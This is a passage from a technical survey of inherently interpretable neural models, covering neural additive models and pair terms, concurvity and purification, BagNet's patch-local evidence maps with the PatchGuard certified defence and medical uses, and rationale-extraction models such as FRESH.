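| Ordinary deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

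Agarwal and colleagues define AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve, but 0.98 would be surprisingly high by that measure when only 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent. NAMs and EBMs performed about equally well. The NAM closed 84% of the gap between linear regression and the deep network on the FICO data, but only 70% on the housing data.

### Exclusive-or and pairwise terms

A NAM can't represent an effect of one feature that depends on another. The simplest example is exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1 and 0 otherwise. Every additive function of two such features satisfies

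$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0),$$

because each side contains the intercept twice and each of $f_1(0)$, $f_1(1)$, $f_2(0)$ and $f_2(1)$ once. For exclusive-or, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2, so neither more data nor larger networks can help. If all four inputs are equally common, the additive function with the smallest squared error is 0.5 everywhere. Both of its plots are flat, although the two features together determine the answer completely.

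Classification doesn't avoid the problem. To classify all four inputs correctly, the logit would have to be negative at (0,0) and (1,1) and positive at the other two, so the two sums couldn't be equal. (Post-hoc methods that give each feature a single score run into a related limit.)

The usual remedy is to add terms for pairs of features. The resulting model is known as a GA²M:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

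A Neural Additive Model with pair terms is still a SANN with fixed coefficients, but some of its groups contain two features. A pair term can fit exclusive-or because it can store a separate value for each of the four possible inputs. But no sum of single-feature and pair terms can compute whether an odd number of three features are 1.

Pairs can make a large difference on real data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested EBMs with and without pairs on six datasets. Adding pairs cut the RMSE for predicting bike rentals from 99.8 to 49.4, probably because commuters ride at 8 a.m. on working days but not at weekends, so the effect of the hour depends on the day. On the three classification datasets, pairs improved the AUC by at most 0.008.

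The pairs that improve accuracy also make the model harder to read. The bike data have 13 features and therefore 78 possible pairs. By default, the EBM software allows five pairs per feature, which means up to 65 heat maps in addition to 13 curves. A reader can no longer see the full effect of the hour in one plot, because the hour can also appear in up to 12 of the heat maps. Koike adds that the heat maps are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know about the subject.

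Koike's own model, BAM, restricts each pair term to a single smooth peak or valley and chooses the pairs during training. With only 15 terms, it reached an RMSE of 66.0 on the bike data, much lower than the EBM without pairs. On the housing data it did worse than that EBM, 0.589 against 0.550. Koike argues that BAM is easier to read by comparing example plots, but did not test this with users.

Neural versions of the GA²M also have a computational problem, because each pair of features needs its own network. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* reduces the number of parameters by sharing one network across all features. That network outputs a set of basis functions, and each shape function is a different weighted sum of them.

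Even so, in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) could not run the pairwise version of either design on more than about 100 features, which already make 4,950 pairs. They instead fix the number of terms in advance and select the features for each term during training. Each input to a term starts as a weighted average of all the features, and training gradually moves the weight onto a single feature. This makes it feasible to compute 500 single terms and 500 pair terms, though people are unlikely to read 1,000 plots.

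### Where additive models stand now

Additive models with pair terms now compete with the best unrestricted models on tabular data. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking GA2Ms* that a spline-based GA²M ranked in the top third of more than 30 models on a benchmark of 300 datasets. A version with only single-feature terms did worse on the datasets they tested.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also cut connected regions out of the training data for 40 regression datasets and tested models on the missing regions. The GA²M lost less accuracy there than LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree model. They attribute this to the GA²M's smooth curves.

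In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM had the best average rank of six models across 40 datasets, at 2.75 against 2.80 for LightGBM and 3.20 for XGBoost. Its advantage came from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, LightGBM had a slightly higher mean AUC than the EBM, 0.9094 against 0.9080.

The evidence for neural shape functions in particular is weaker. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found that the EBM often predicted better than IGANN, a neural additive model that also took much longer to run. An earlier study had favoured IGANN, but Billa et al. point out that the EBM's pair terms were switched off in that study.

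In a broader review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) collected results from 143 papers and 430 datasets and also found that neither type of model was better overall. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows and more features, though their advantage shrank over time. The review covers GAMs in general, with little on NAMs specifically.

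The better argument for NAMs is their flexibility. Agarwal and colleagues trained one NAM on six related synthetic tasks, letting the tasks share shape functions. Its mean squared error was 34% lower than that of six separate NAMs. They say that boosted-tree GAMs would need substantial changes to do this.

*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) goes further and relaxes additivity by letting the context influence a feature's contribution, so a single curve per feature no longer describes the model on every input.

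### Several sets of plots for the same predictions

Suppose two features are identical, so $x_1 = x_2$ in every row, and the target is $y = x_1$. A NAM can fit the data perfectly with $f_1(x) = x$ and $f_2(x) = 0$, or with the roles reversed. It can also use $f_1(x) = x + 100x^2$ and $f_2(x) = -100x^2$, which are both strongly curved, because their quadratic terms cancel in every row.

These models are different functions. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the first outputs 1 and the last outputs −299. Each model's plots describe it correctly, but the data contain no such rows and so give no reason to prefer one model over another.

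The general problem is concurvity, which occurs when functions of separate features, not all of them zero, add up to a constant on the data. Any such combination can be added to a NAM without changing its predictions on that data. In practice the sum is usually only close to constant, but the individual curves are still poorly determined.

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, show that checking the raw features for correlation can miss correlation between their contributions in a NAM. They drew $x_1$ from a normal distribution and set $x_2 = |x_1|$, which makes the two features uncorrelated, and used $x_2$ as the target. In the trained NAM, the two features' contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

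They propose a penalty on the average absolute correlation between contributions:

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl|\mathrm{Corr}\bigl(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j)\bigr)\bigr|.$$

In the example with $|x_1|$, the penalty brought the correlation down to −0.03. Siems and colleagues then trained 60 NAMs without the penalty and 60 with it on the California housing data, varying the random starting weights. Without the penalty, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled out. The penalty made both contributions small and made estimates of each feature's importance vary less from one network to the next, but it raised the RMSE by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

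The penalty makes the plots tidier, but it doesn't show which of two duplicate features matters. When Siems and colleagues trained NAMs on identical features, the penalty pushed each network to use one of them, and the choice varied with the starting weights. Longitude and latitude behaved similarly in the housing data. Feature dropout instead resolves the ambiguity by spreading credit across the features. A user who sees plots from a single trained network can't tell how much of a curve reflects the data and how much reflects such choices made in training. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) describe several such ambiguities and urge caution in calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use.

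### Purification

Pair terms create a further ambiguity, even if every combination of features occurs in the data. A pair term can absorb the effects of its two features, so the same function has many exact decompositions. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with logical AND, which is 1 only if both features are 1. The table shows two ways to compute it.

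| $(x_1, x_2)$ | Pair term only | Intercept + $f_1$ + $f_2$ + $f_{12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 |

In the first version neither feature has any effect of its own, and in the second both do.

Lengerich and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by requiring that a pair term contain only what single-feature terms can't express. Their algorithm, purification, starts with the pair term as a table of values. It subtracts each row's average from that row and adds it to the term for the feature that defines the rows, then does the same for the columns. For AND, the row averages are 0 for $x_1 = 0$ and 0.5 for $x_1 = 1$, so these values move into $f_1$. The column averages of what remains are −0.25 and 0.25, and they move into $f_2$.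 Finally, the average of $f_1$, 0.25, moves into the intercept. No step changes the predictions, and the result is the second version in the table.

Purified OR has an intercept of 0.75, the same single-feature terms as AND, and a pair term with the opposite sign. Both functions therefore contain the same kind of interaction, exclusive-or, plus single-feature effects.

Lengerich and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model with pair terms on the California housing data. Before purification, its heat map for longitude and latitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The anomaly disappeared after the algorithm moved the single-feature effects out of the heat map.

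Purified effects are unique only for a given distribution of the data, because the averages depend on how common each combination of inputs is. If all combinations are equally common, changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises its purified term in AND by 0.5. If each feature is instead 1 in 90% of rows, independently of the other, the same change raises the term by 0.9, although the function is identical. Lengerich and colleagues found that on real data, the choice of distribution sometimes changed the purified effects dramatically. The true distribution is also hard to estimate from a limited sample.

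In *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2025) designed shape functions that allow only one decomposition. Their curves were much more stable than those of existing networks when the training data or starting weights changed, but users must specify the terms in advance. A follow-up by Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model*, searches for terms with more features with less computation.

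### Faithful to the model, not to the world

Agarwal and colleagues call the plots of a NAM "an exact description" of how it computes a prediction. This is true, but the plots may not correctly describe what causes the outcome. For example, their intensive care model predicts a lower risk of death for patients with AIDS than for other patients. Doctors told them that this is probably correct, because AIDS is more treatable than other conditions that bring people to intensive care. The plot doesn't imply that AIDS protects people.

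Another plot shows a sudden drop in risk at a value of 332 on a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood. The drop is an artefact of missing data. Most patients never had the measurement, often because doctors thought they didn't need it, and someone had filled in the average, 332, for them. The plot is faithful to the model and made the problem easy to find, but a doctor would be wrong to read the drop as a fact about oxygen.

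The distinction also matters when people edit a model. Agarwal and colleagues trained a NAM to predict reoffending from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and its plot for race showed a higher predicted risk for Black defendants than for white or Asian defendants. They suggest keeping race during training and then setting its term to zero. If developers left race out from the start, correlated features could take over its role.

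Setting the race term to zero removes exactly what the model computes from race. Because of concurvity, however, correlated features may already carry part of the same effect, and the edit would leave that part in place. This NAM was also trained with feature dropout, which encourages effects to spread across correlated features.

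## One image patch per term: BagNet

BagNet has one term for each small square patch of an image. A Neural Additive Model with one term per pixel would be of little use for photographs, because the brightness of a single pixel has almost nothing to do with what the picture shows.

The idea behind BagNet is older than deep learning. A bag-of-words model classifies a document by counting its words and ignoring their order. Researchers later treated images the same way, sorting small patches into a vocabulary of "visual words" and counting them. According to Brendel and Bethge, such models reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. (Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's five highest scores.) BagNet also adds up evidence from small patches, but it uses a deep network to evaluate each patch.

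### The receptive field

Most image classifiers of that period were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer computes each value from a small window of the previous layer, often three by three positions. Stacking layers widens the region of the image that each value depends on. In one dimension, a value computed through two layers with windows of three depends on five inputs. If one of the windows shrinks to a single position, the value depends on only three.

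The receptive field of a position is the set of input pixels that can affect its value. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, report a receptive field 483 pixels wide for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. ImageNet pictures are usually 224 pixels wide when they enter the network, so every final position can depend on the whole picture.

BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3×3 windows reduced to 1×1. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which uses BagNet as half of its diagnostic system, describes the largest version. Only the first block in each of the four stages keeps a 3×3 window, and a 1×1 layer followed by a 3×3 layer replaces the original 7×7 layer at the start. These five 3×3 windows widen the receptive field to 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33 pixels. The steps grow because the network lowers its resolution along the way, which moves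 neighbouring positions further apart in the image. Brendel and Bethge trained BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, named after their patch sizes in pixels.

### An exact heatmap for every class

BagNet condenses each patch into a vector of 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier turns the vector into one score per class, called the class evidence. The logit for a class is the average of its evidence over all patches. In SANN terms, the evidence is the atom.

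Suppose an image has only four patches, each vector has two numbers, and the classifier for "bicycle" multiplies those numbers by 2 and −1.

| Patch | Vector | Evidence for "bicycle" | Contribution (evidence ÷ 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (2, 0) | 4 | 1.00 |
| Top right | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Bottom left | (0, 3) | −3 | −0.75 |
| Bottom right | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.50 |
| **Average (last column: total)** | **(1, 1)** | **1** | **1.00** |

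If we classify each patch and then average, the logit is 1. If we average the vectors first and then classify the result, we get $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 1$, which is also 1. The order never matters, because both steps are linear:

$$W\Bigl(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\Bigr) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(W z_i + b\bigr).$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector for patch $i$, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and intercepts of the classifier. The heatmap of evidence for a class therefore adds up exactly to that class's logit. If there were a ReLU between the average and the classifier, the equality would fail and the logit could not be divided into separate contributions from each patch.

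An ordinary ResNet-50 also averages its final vectors and then applies a linear classifier. As Xiang and colleagues point out, applying the classifier to each vector first and then averaging gives the same result, so ResNet-50 has an exact heatmap in the same sense as BagNet. But each value in that heatmap may depend on the entire picture, so a high value at the top left doesn't mean that the evidence is there. BagNet's contribution is to limit each value to a single image patch.

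### Testing locality

We can easily test this guarantee by altering pixels outside a patch and running the network again. The evidence for that patch must stay the same. In the four-patch example, changing the bottom-left patch might raise its evidence from −3 to 5. The logit would then rise from 1 to 3, but the evidence for the other three patches would not change.

The guarantee would fail if any layer used a statistic of the whole image, such as its average brightness. During training, BagNet's batch normalization layers rescale values using averages over many images and positions. After training, these layers normally use fixed constants, so the guarantee holds for the finished network.

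Locality also implies that distant changes don't interact. Let $\ell(x)$ be the logit for a class and let $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ be changes to separate parts of the image. Brendel and Bethge note that a BagNet with patches of $q$ pixels satisfies

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Bigl(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Bigr) = \sum_i \bigl(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\bigr)$$

as long as the changes are more than $q$ pixels apart. The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects.

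Even so, a patch's contribution equals the effect of removing it only if the network assigns zero evidence to the patch that replaces it. If a grey patch has evidence of −0.4, painting the top left patch grey lowers the logit by 1.10 instead of 1.00.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

BagNet-17 reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, which popularized deep learning for image recognition in 2012. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. BagNet is slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because it keeps a higher resolution through its layers.

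The heatmaps showed that BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera. It recognised book jackets mainly by their lettering, and so confused them with websites and printed T-shirts. In one picture it mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, and the patches that contributed most to that prediction showed the edges of sliced cucumber.

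Brendel and Bethge replaced every value in BagNet-33's heatmaps with one or zero, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold. For some thresholds, the top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original. The network seems to rely mostly on how many patches show evidence for a class, so small differences between two patches' values probably mean little.

### Comparisons with ordinary networks

Brendel and Bethge also asked whether ordinary networks work like BagNets. Their first test scrambled images with an algorithm that preserves local textures but destroys overall shapes. People find such images much harder to recognise, but the accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNet or DenseNet, so the result applies to only one type of network.

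In another test, Brendel and Bethge measured interactions between image patches by comparing the sum of the effects of masking each patch alone with the effect of masking them all together. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

They also used BagNet's heatmaps to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. After they masked the 100 small squares that BagNet-17 ranked highest, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class was 0.263. With DeepLIFT, the best of four post-hoc methods that had full access to ResNet-50, it was 0.379. BagNet's heatmaps also lowered the probability more on VGG-16, but only slightly (0.151 against 0.162). The networks evidently rely on many of the same image regions, but this doesn't show that a BagNet heatmap explains ResNet-50. Heavily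 masked images also differ from anything these networks saw in training.

Brendel and Bethge concluded that deep networks had improved on the older bag-of-features models mostly through better tuning rather than a different strategy. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) cites their result as a sign that local information may be enough to "solve" ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge's evidence is good for VGG-16 but weaker for the deeper networks. It dates from 2019 and covers only convolutional networks, so it can't settle how today's image models work.

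### PatchGuard: a proof that depends on locality

An adversarial patch is a small square, such as a sticker, that an attacker designs to make a classifier give the wrong answer. When Xiang and colleagues added patches covering 3% of the pixels to ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% of the pictures. ResNet-50's receptive field is wider than the picture, so the patch can affect every position in the final feature map.

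In a BagNet it can affect only a few. If the adversarial patch is $p$ pixels wide, the receptive field is $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring positions are $s$ pixels apart, the number of affected positions in each direction is at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil.$$

A 32-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-pixel image. With $r = 17$ and $s = 8$, it affects at most 6 positions along each axis, or 36 of roughly 676.

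An attacker who can affect only a few positions can still raise the evidence there enough to dominate the average. PatchGuard therefore replaces the average with robust masking. For each class, it sets negative evidence to zero, deletes the window of $w \times w$ positions with the most evidence, and adds up the rest.

To see how this leads to a proof, suppose there are four positions and an attacker controls any one of them.

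| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for "dog" (correct) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Evidence for "cat" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker plants a value to raise the total for "cat". The mask deletes either that value or one at least as large, so "cat" ends up with no more than the sum of the three positions outside the attacker's control, which is at most 4. The attacker can also set one "dog" value to zero, and the mask then deletes the largest value left, but "dog" still keeps at least 7. Since 7 is more than 4, no attack at a single position can change the answer to "cat".

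PatchGuard runs the same check for every possible window and every wrong class. If a picture passes, the prediction is certified, meaning it is correct whatever the attacker draws. On ImageNet, with patches covering 1% of the pixels, the BagNet-17 version classified 55.1% of unaltered pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 32.3%. With 3% patches, these figures were 54.1% and 19.7%, compared with a certified accuracy of 11.2% for the best earlier defence in the comparison. On an easier subset with 10 classes, certified accuracy against 3% patches was 83.0%.

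These 2020 results cover one square patch at a time. They also show that locality is useful for more than explanation. If pixels outside a receptive field could influence its evidence, an attacker could affect more than $w \times w$ positions and the proof would fail.

### Patch classifiers for medical images

Many diseases appear as small spots in an image, which suits a network that looks at small patches. In diabetic retinopathy, for example, tiny bulges and bleeds form in the blood vessels of the retina. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a BagNet-33 trained on about 34,000 retinal photographs to detect the disease. An L1 penalty on the evidence keeps most of the heatmap close to zero.

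On the internal test set, this sparse BagNet had an accuracy of 0.906 and an AUC of 0.904, against 0.914 and 0.935 for ResNet-50. It missed more cases, with a sensitivity of 0.709 against 0.765. ResNet-50 also had the higher AUC on six of ten external datasets. The paper's word "comparable" is fair for accuracy but a little generous for AUC.

The sparse BagNet's heatmaps were much better than post-hoc ones at finding lesions. On the internal test images, about 94% of the regions they highlighted contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked, compared with 66% for guided backpropagation, a gradient method, on ResNet-50.

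Six ophthalmologists, three of them authors of the paper, then graded difficult images with different kinds of help:

| Help | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.611 | 15.2 s |
| The model's prediction and confidence | 0.758 | 15.9 s |
| The same, plus boxes around suspicious patches | 0.786 | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction itself. The boxes mainly saved time, presumably because the doctors knew where to look.

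*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) enforces locality more directly. It cuts a 512×512-pixel chest X-ray into 64 non-overlapping squares, runs the same network on each one and averages the logits. Any image classifier can score the patches. Across 14 findings, the average AUROC was 0.902, against 0.911 for the same network on whole images. On the 10 findings for which radiologists had outlined the affected areas, the two were almost equal, at 0.907 and 0.908. Pneumonia was the main exception, and larger patches helped there.

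The highest point of MedicalPatchNet's heatmap fell inside the outlined area in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 81.4% for a radiologist. Grad-CAM and its variants overlapped better with the outlines when the analysis included only correctly detected findings.

Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Wienholt and colleagues warn that matching human labels doesn't establish faithfulness. If a network detected fractures only from the letter "R" or "L" on the film, a method that correctly highlighted the letter would never match the human labels. Locality is a better reason to trust the heatmap, because a letter can affect the output only through the squares that contain it. In one X-ray that the network wrongly labelled as a collapsed lung, the heatmap traced the patient's chest tube, a sign of treatment that the network had evidently learned as a shortcut.

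Small patches are less suitable when the signs of a disease are large. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Ofosu Mensah and Berens, 2025) compared a plain BagNet-33 with ResNet-50 on two eye diseases. The two models had nearly the same accuracy at grading diabetic retinopathy (0.859 for BagNet-33 and 0.857 for ResNet-50), but BagNet-33 was less accurate on age-related macular degeneration (0.745 versus 0.782), which tends to produce larger lesions.

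### Evidence maps without locality

The hybrid model in that comparison is meant to close the gap by adding self-attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different positions, between BagNet and the final average. This raised BagNet's accuracy on macular degeneration to 0.768. The evidence map still adds up exactly to the logit, but each value in it now depends on other patches in the same neighbourhood. Djoumessi and colleagues call the hybrid's maps "faithful and localized", and the maps did point to retinal lesions more precisely than plain BagNet's. However, this is an empirical result and no longer follows from the architecture.

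*Soft-CAM* (2025) modifies ordinary convolutional networks so that the prediction is exactly the average of an evidence map, but the receptive fields remain as large as in the original network. *This actually looks like that* (2024) keeps BagNet's 33-pixel receptive field and compares patches of a retinal scan with learned prototypes, so each match refers to a small area.

The difference matters most for vision transformers, which have largely replaced convolutional networks in research. They divide an image into patches, but every layer mixes information between patches. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026) call *SAP-ViT*, their transformer for medical images, "self-attributing" because its logit is an exact weighted sum over the final patch vectors. Each vector may contain information from the whole image, as they acknowledge, so SAP-ViT lacks the locality that defines a SANN.

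To trace the evidence back to the input, Zhang and colleagues train a second network that estimates the context each final vector contains and looks for input patches that resemble that context. They describe the result as approximate. One reason to doubt it is that the training rewards the estimated context for resembling the patch's own input, which favours maps that point back to the same place, wherever the information came from.

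Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, show that a patch's final vector can be a poor description of the patch. They applied the classifiers of trained vision transformers to individual patch vectors, and counted the images in which patches on the object scored higher on average than patches in the background. This was true of 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16, a standard transformer, but only 1.4% for DeiT-S/16, which is also an accurate classifier. Most of these networks don't use the patch scores to make their predictions, so the result doesn't directly contradict SAP-ViT. But it does mean that one can't assume a transformer's vector describes the patch it came from, whereas BagNet computes each vector from a single patch.

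### Single pixels, patch scorers and distant relations

Even with locality, a patch score doesn't determine scores for single pixels. In the sparse BagNet for retinas, patches are 33 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, so one pixel can belong to 25 of them. Suppose a strip of three pixels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, is covered by two patches, $\{a, b\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, each with evidence 2. If $b$ is responsible for all the evidence, the pixel scores are (0, 4, 0), and if $a$ and $c$ are, the scores are (2, 0, 2). Splitting each patch's evidence equally gives (1, 2, 1), which also fits. The smooth heatmaps that people see therefore depend on a convention for spreading each patch's value over its pixels.

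MedicalPatchNet's patches don't overlap, but its map is a coarse grid of 64 squares. Wienholt and colleagues make a smoother map by shifting the image a few pixels at a time, rerunning the network and averaging the maps. Shifting by single pixels takes 4,096 runs. Each shifted copy also has its own logit, so the smooth map doesn't correspond to any single prediction, and only the coarse map adds up exactly to the output.

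BagNet does not show how it computes the evidence from each patch. A 33×33-pixel colour patch contains 3,267 numbers, which BagNet processes with a deep network that is no easier to understand than any other. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge this and use the word "interpretability" only for how the evidence from patches is added up.

BagNet and MedicalPatchNet can't use relations between distant parts of an image. Brendel and Bethge point out that a BagNet would find more evidence for "bicycle" in five loose wheels than in a photograph of a complete bicycle. Shuffling the 64 squares of a chest X-ray would leave MedicalPatchNet's output unchanged. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of fluid congestion in the lungs, which often involves an enlarged heart and cloudy areas in both lungs. An average can require a certain amount of total evidence, but it can't require both signs, because very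 strong evidence of one can make up for the absence of the other.

Biases that affect the whole image are also hard to see. If one hospital's scanner gives every X-ray a slightly different contrast, and the network learns to associate that contrast with a disease, all 64 squares will contribute a little. The map is correct, but a doctor can't tell from its even colour that the contrast is the cause.

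Some of these problems come from fixing the patches in advance. You et al. argue that such rigid groups are unlikely to match the sets of features that matter together.

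## One selected subset: FRESH and rationale models

Rationale models choose a group of features for each input and predict from that group alone, whereas BagNet divides every image into patches in the same way. Researchers have developed rationale models mainly for text, where the features are words or tokens.

A rationale is a part of a text that justifies its label. For the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is very good", with the label "positive", the rationale might be "very good". *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) requires a rationale to be short, so that people can read it, and sufficient for nearly the same prediction as the full text. Later work often adds comprehensiveness, which *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) defines as the requirement that nobody should be able to infer the label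 from the words left out. "Very good" arguably fails this test, because "thin but" hints that praise will follow.

### Training a selector and a predictor together

People have marked rationales by hand in some datasets, but most datasets contain only labels. Lei and colleagues therefore train two networks to find rationales from the labels alone. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being kept. Random draws with these probabilities produce a mask $z$, and the predictor receives only the kept words. Both networks learn to minimise

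$$\mathrm{cost}(z) = \lVert \mathrm{pred}(x, z) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises each kept word, and the third penalises each switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. With $\lambda_1 = 0.01$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.02$, keeping "very good" in the example gives a penalty of 0.04, for two words and one switch. Keeping "thin" and "good" gives a penalty of 0.08, for two words and three switches.

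Training is difficult because each $z_t$ is either 0 or 1. Neural networks learn through small changes to their parameters, guided by the effect on the loss, but a small change in a probability usually leaves the drawn mask unchanged. Averaging the loss over all possible masks would avoid the draws, but a text of 145 words, the average length of a beer review in the experiments of Lei and colleagues, has more than $10^{43}$ possible masks.

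Lei and colleagues instead use a method known as REINFORCE, which relies on the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}(z)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{cost}(z)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid x)\bigr],$$

where the gradients are with respect to the selector's parameters. The method draws a few masks, measures their costs and makes the cheaper ones more likely. This gives the right gradient on average, but each estimate is noisy, because a single cost for the whole mask doesn't reveal which words were worth keeping.

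Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replace the zero-or-one draw with one that can also land in between. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. The model draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$k = \bigl(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\bigr)^{1/a}, \qquad t = l + (r-l)\,k, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, t)).$$

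The constants $l$, slightly below 0, and $r$, slightly above 1, stretch the range of $k$. The last step then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With $a = b = 0.5$, $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$, a draw of $u = 0.05$ gives $z = 0$, a draw of 0.5 gives 0.58 and a draw of 0.9 gives 1. Across all draws, the word has a 16% chance of a weight of exactly 0 and a 21% chance of exactly 1. When $z$ falls between 0 and 1, a small change in $a$ or $b$ changes $z$ slightly, so ordinary gradient training works. The expected share of kept words also has a simple formula, so users can specify how much text to keep, and training adjusts the penalties to match.

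Both teams tested their models on beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and palate separately. For 994 reviews, annotators also marked which sentences discuss each aspect. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect, when the models kept 13 to 14% of the words for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
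|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These figures measure plausibility, since they compare the selection with human labels. They also depend on how the data was prepared. People who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste as well, which could lead the model to confuse the aspects, so Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

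Lei and colleagues tested their model on a second task, finding similar questions in a technical support forum. It scored 54.6 with rationales of about 12% of the words, compared with 53.0 with the full body of the question and 60.0 with its title. Bastings and colleagues tested their model on classifying sentences into five levels of sentiment. It reached 45.8% accuracy when it kept about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for a model trained with REINFORCE and 47.4% for the full text.

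Joint training has a further problem, which smoother gradients don't remove. The predictor learns from whatever the selector gives it, and the selector learns only from the predictor's errors. *FR* (2022) explains that the predictor can overfit uninformative words that a poor selector has chosen, and then return misleading feedback. Its remedy is for both networks to share the part that reads the text. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) found that the predictor can be highly accurate even when the selector picks trivial patterns. (Joint training can also lead to leakage.)

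Joint designs are still in use. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) makes hard choices but trains with the gradients of a smooth approximation. It penalises the squared difference between the rationale's actual and desired lengths, and also has the model learn from a teacher model.

### The FRESH pipeline

Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by training the parts one after another. Their method, FRESH ("Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding"), begins with a support model, a classifier trained on full texts in the usual way. The support model is BERT, a transformer already trained on large amounts of text, or one of its variants. FRESH uses this model only to score tokens, not for its predictions.

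The scores can come from any post-hoc method. Jain and colleagues tried gradients and attention. For the latter, they take the position whose vector BERT uses for classification and measure how much attention it pays to each token in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units. For the film review, the scores might be:

| The | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | very | good |
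|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A simple rule then turns the scores into a mask. Suppose we keep 30% of the text, which is three tokens. The top-$k$ rule keeps the three tokens with the highest scores, "thin", "very" and "good". The contiguous rule keeps the three-token span with the highest total score, "is very good", at 0.43. The next best span, "is thin but", has a total of 0.35.

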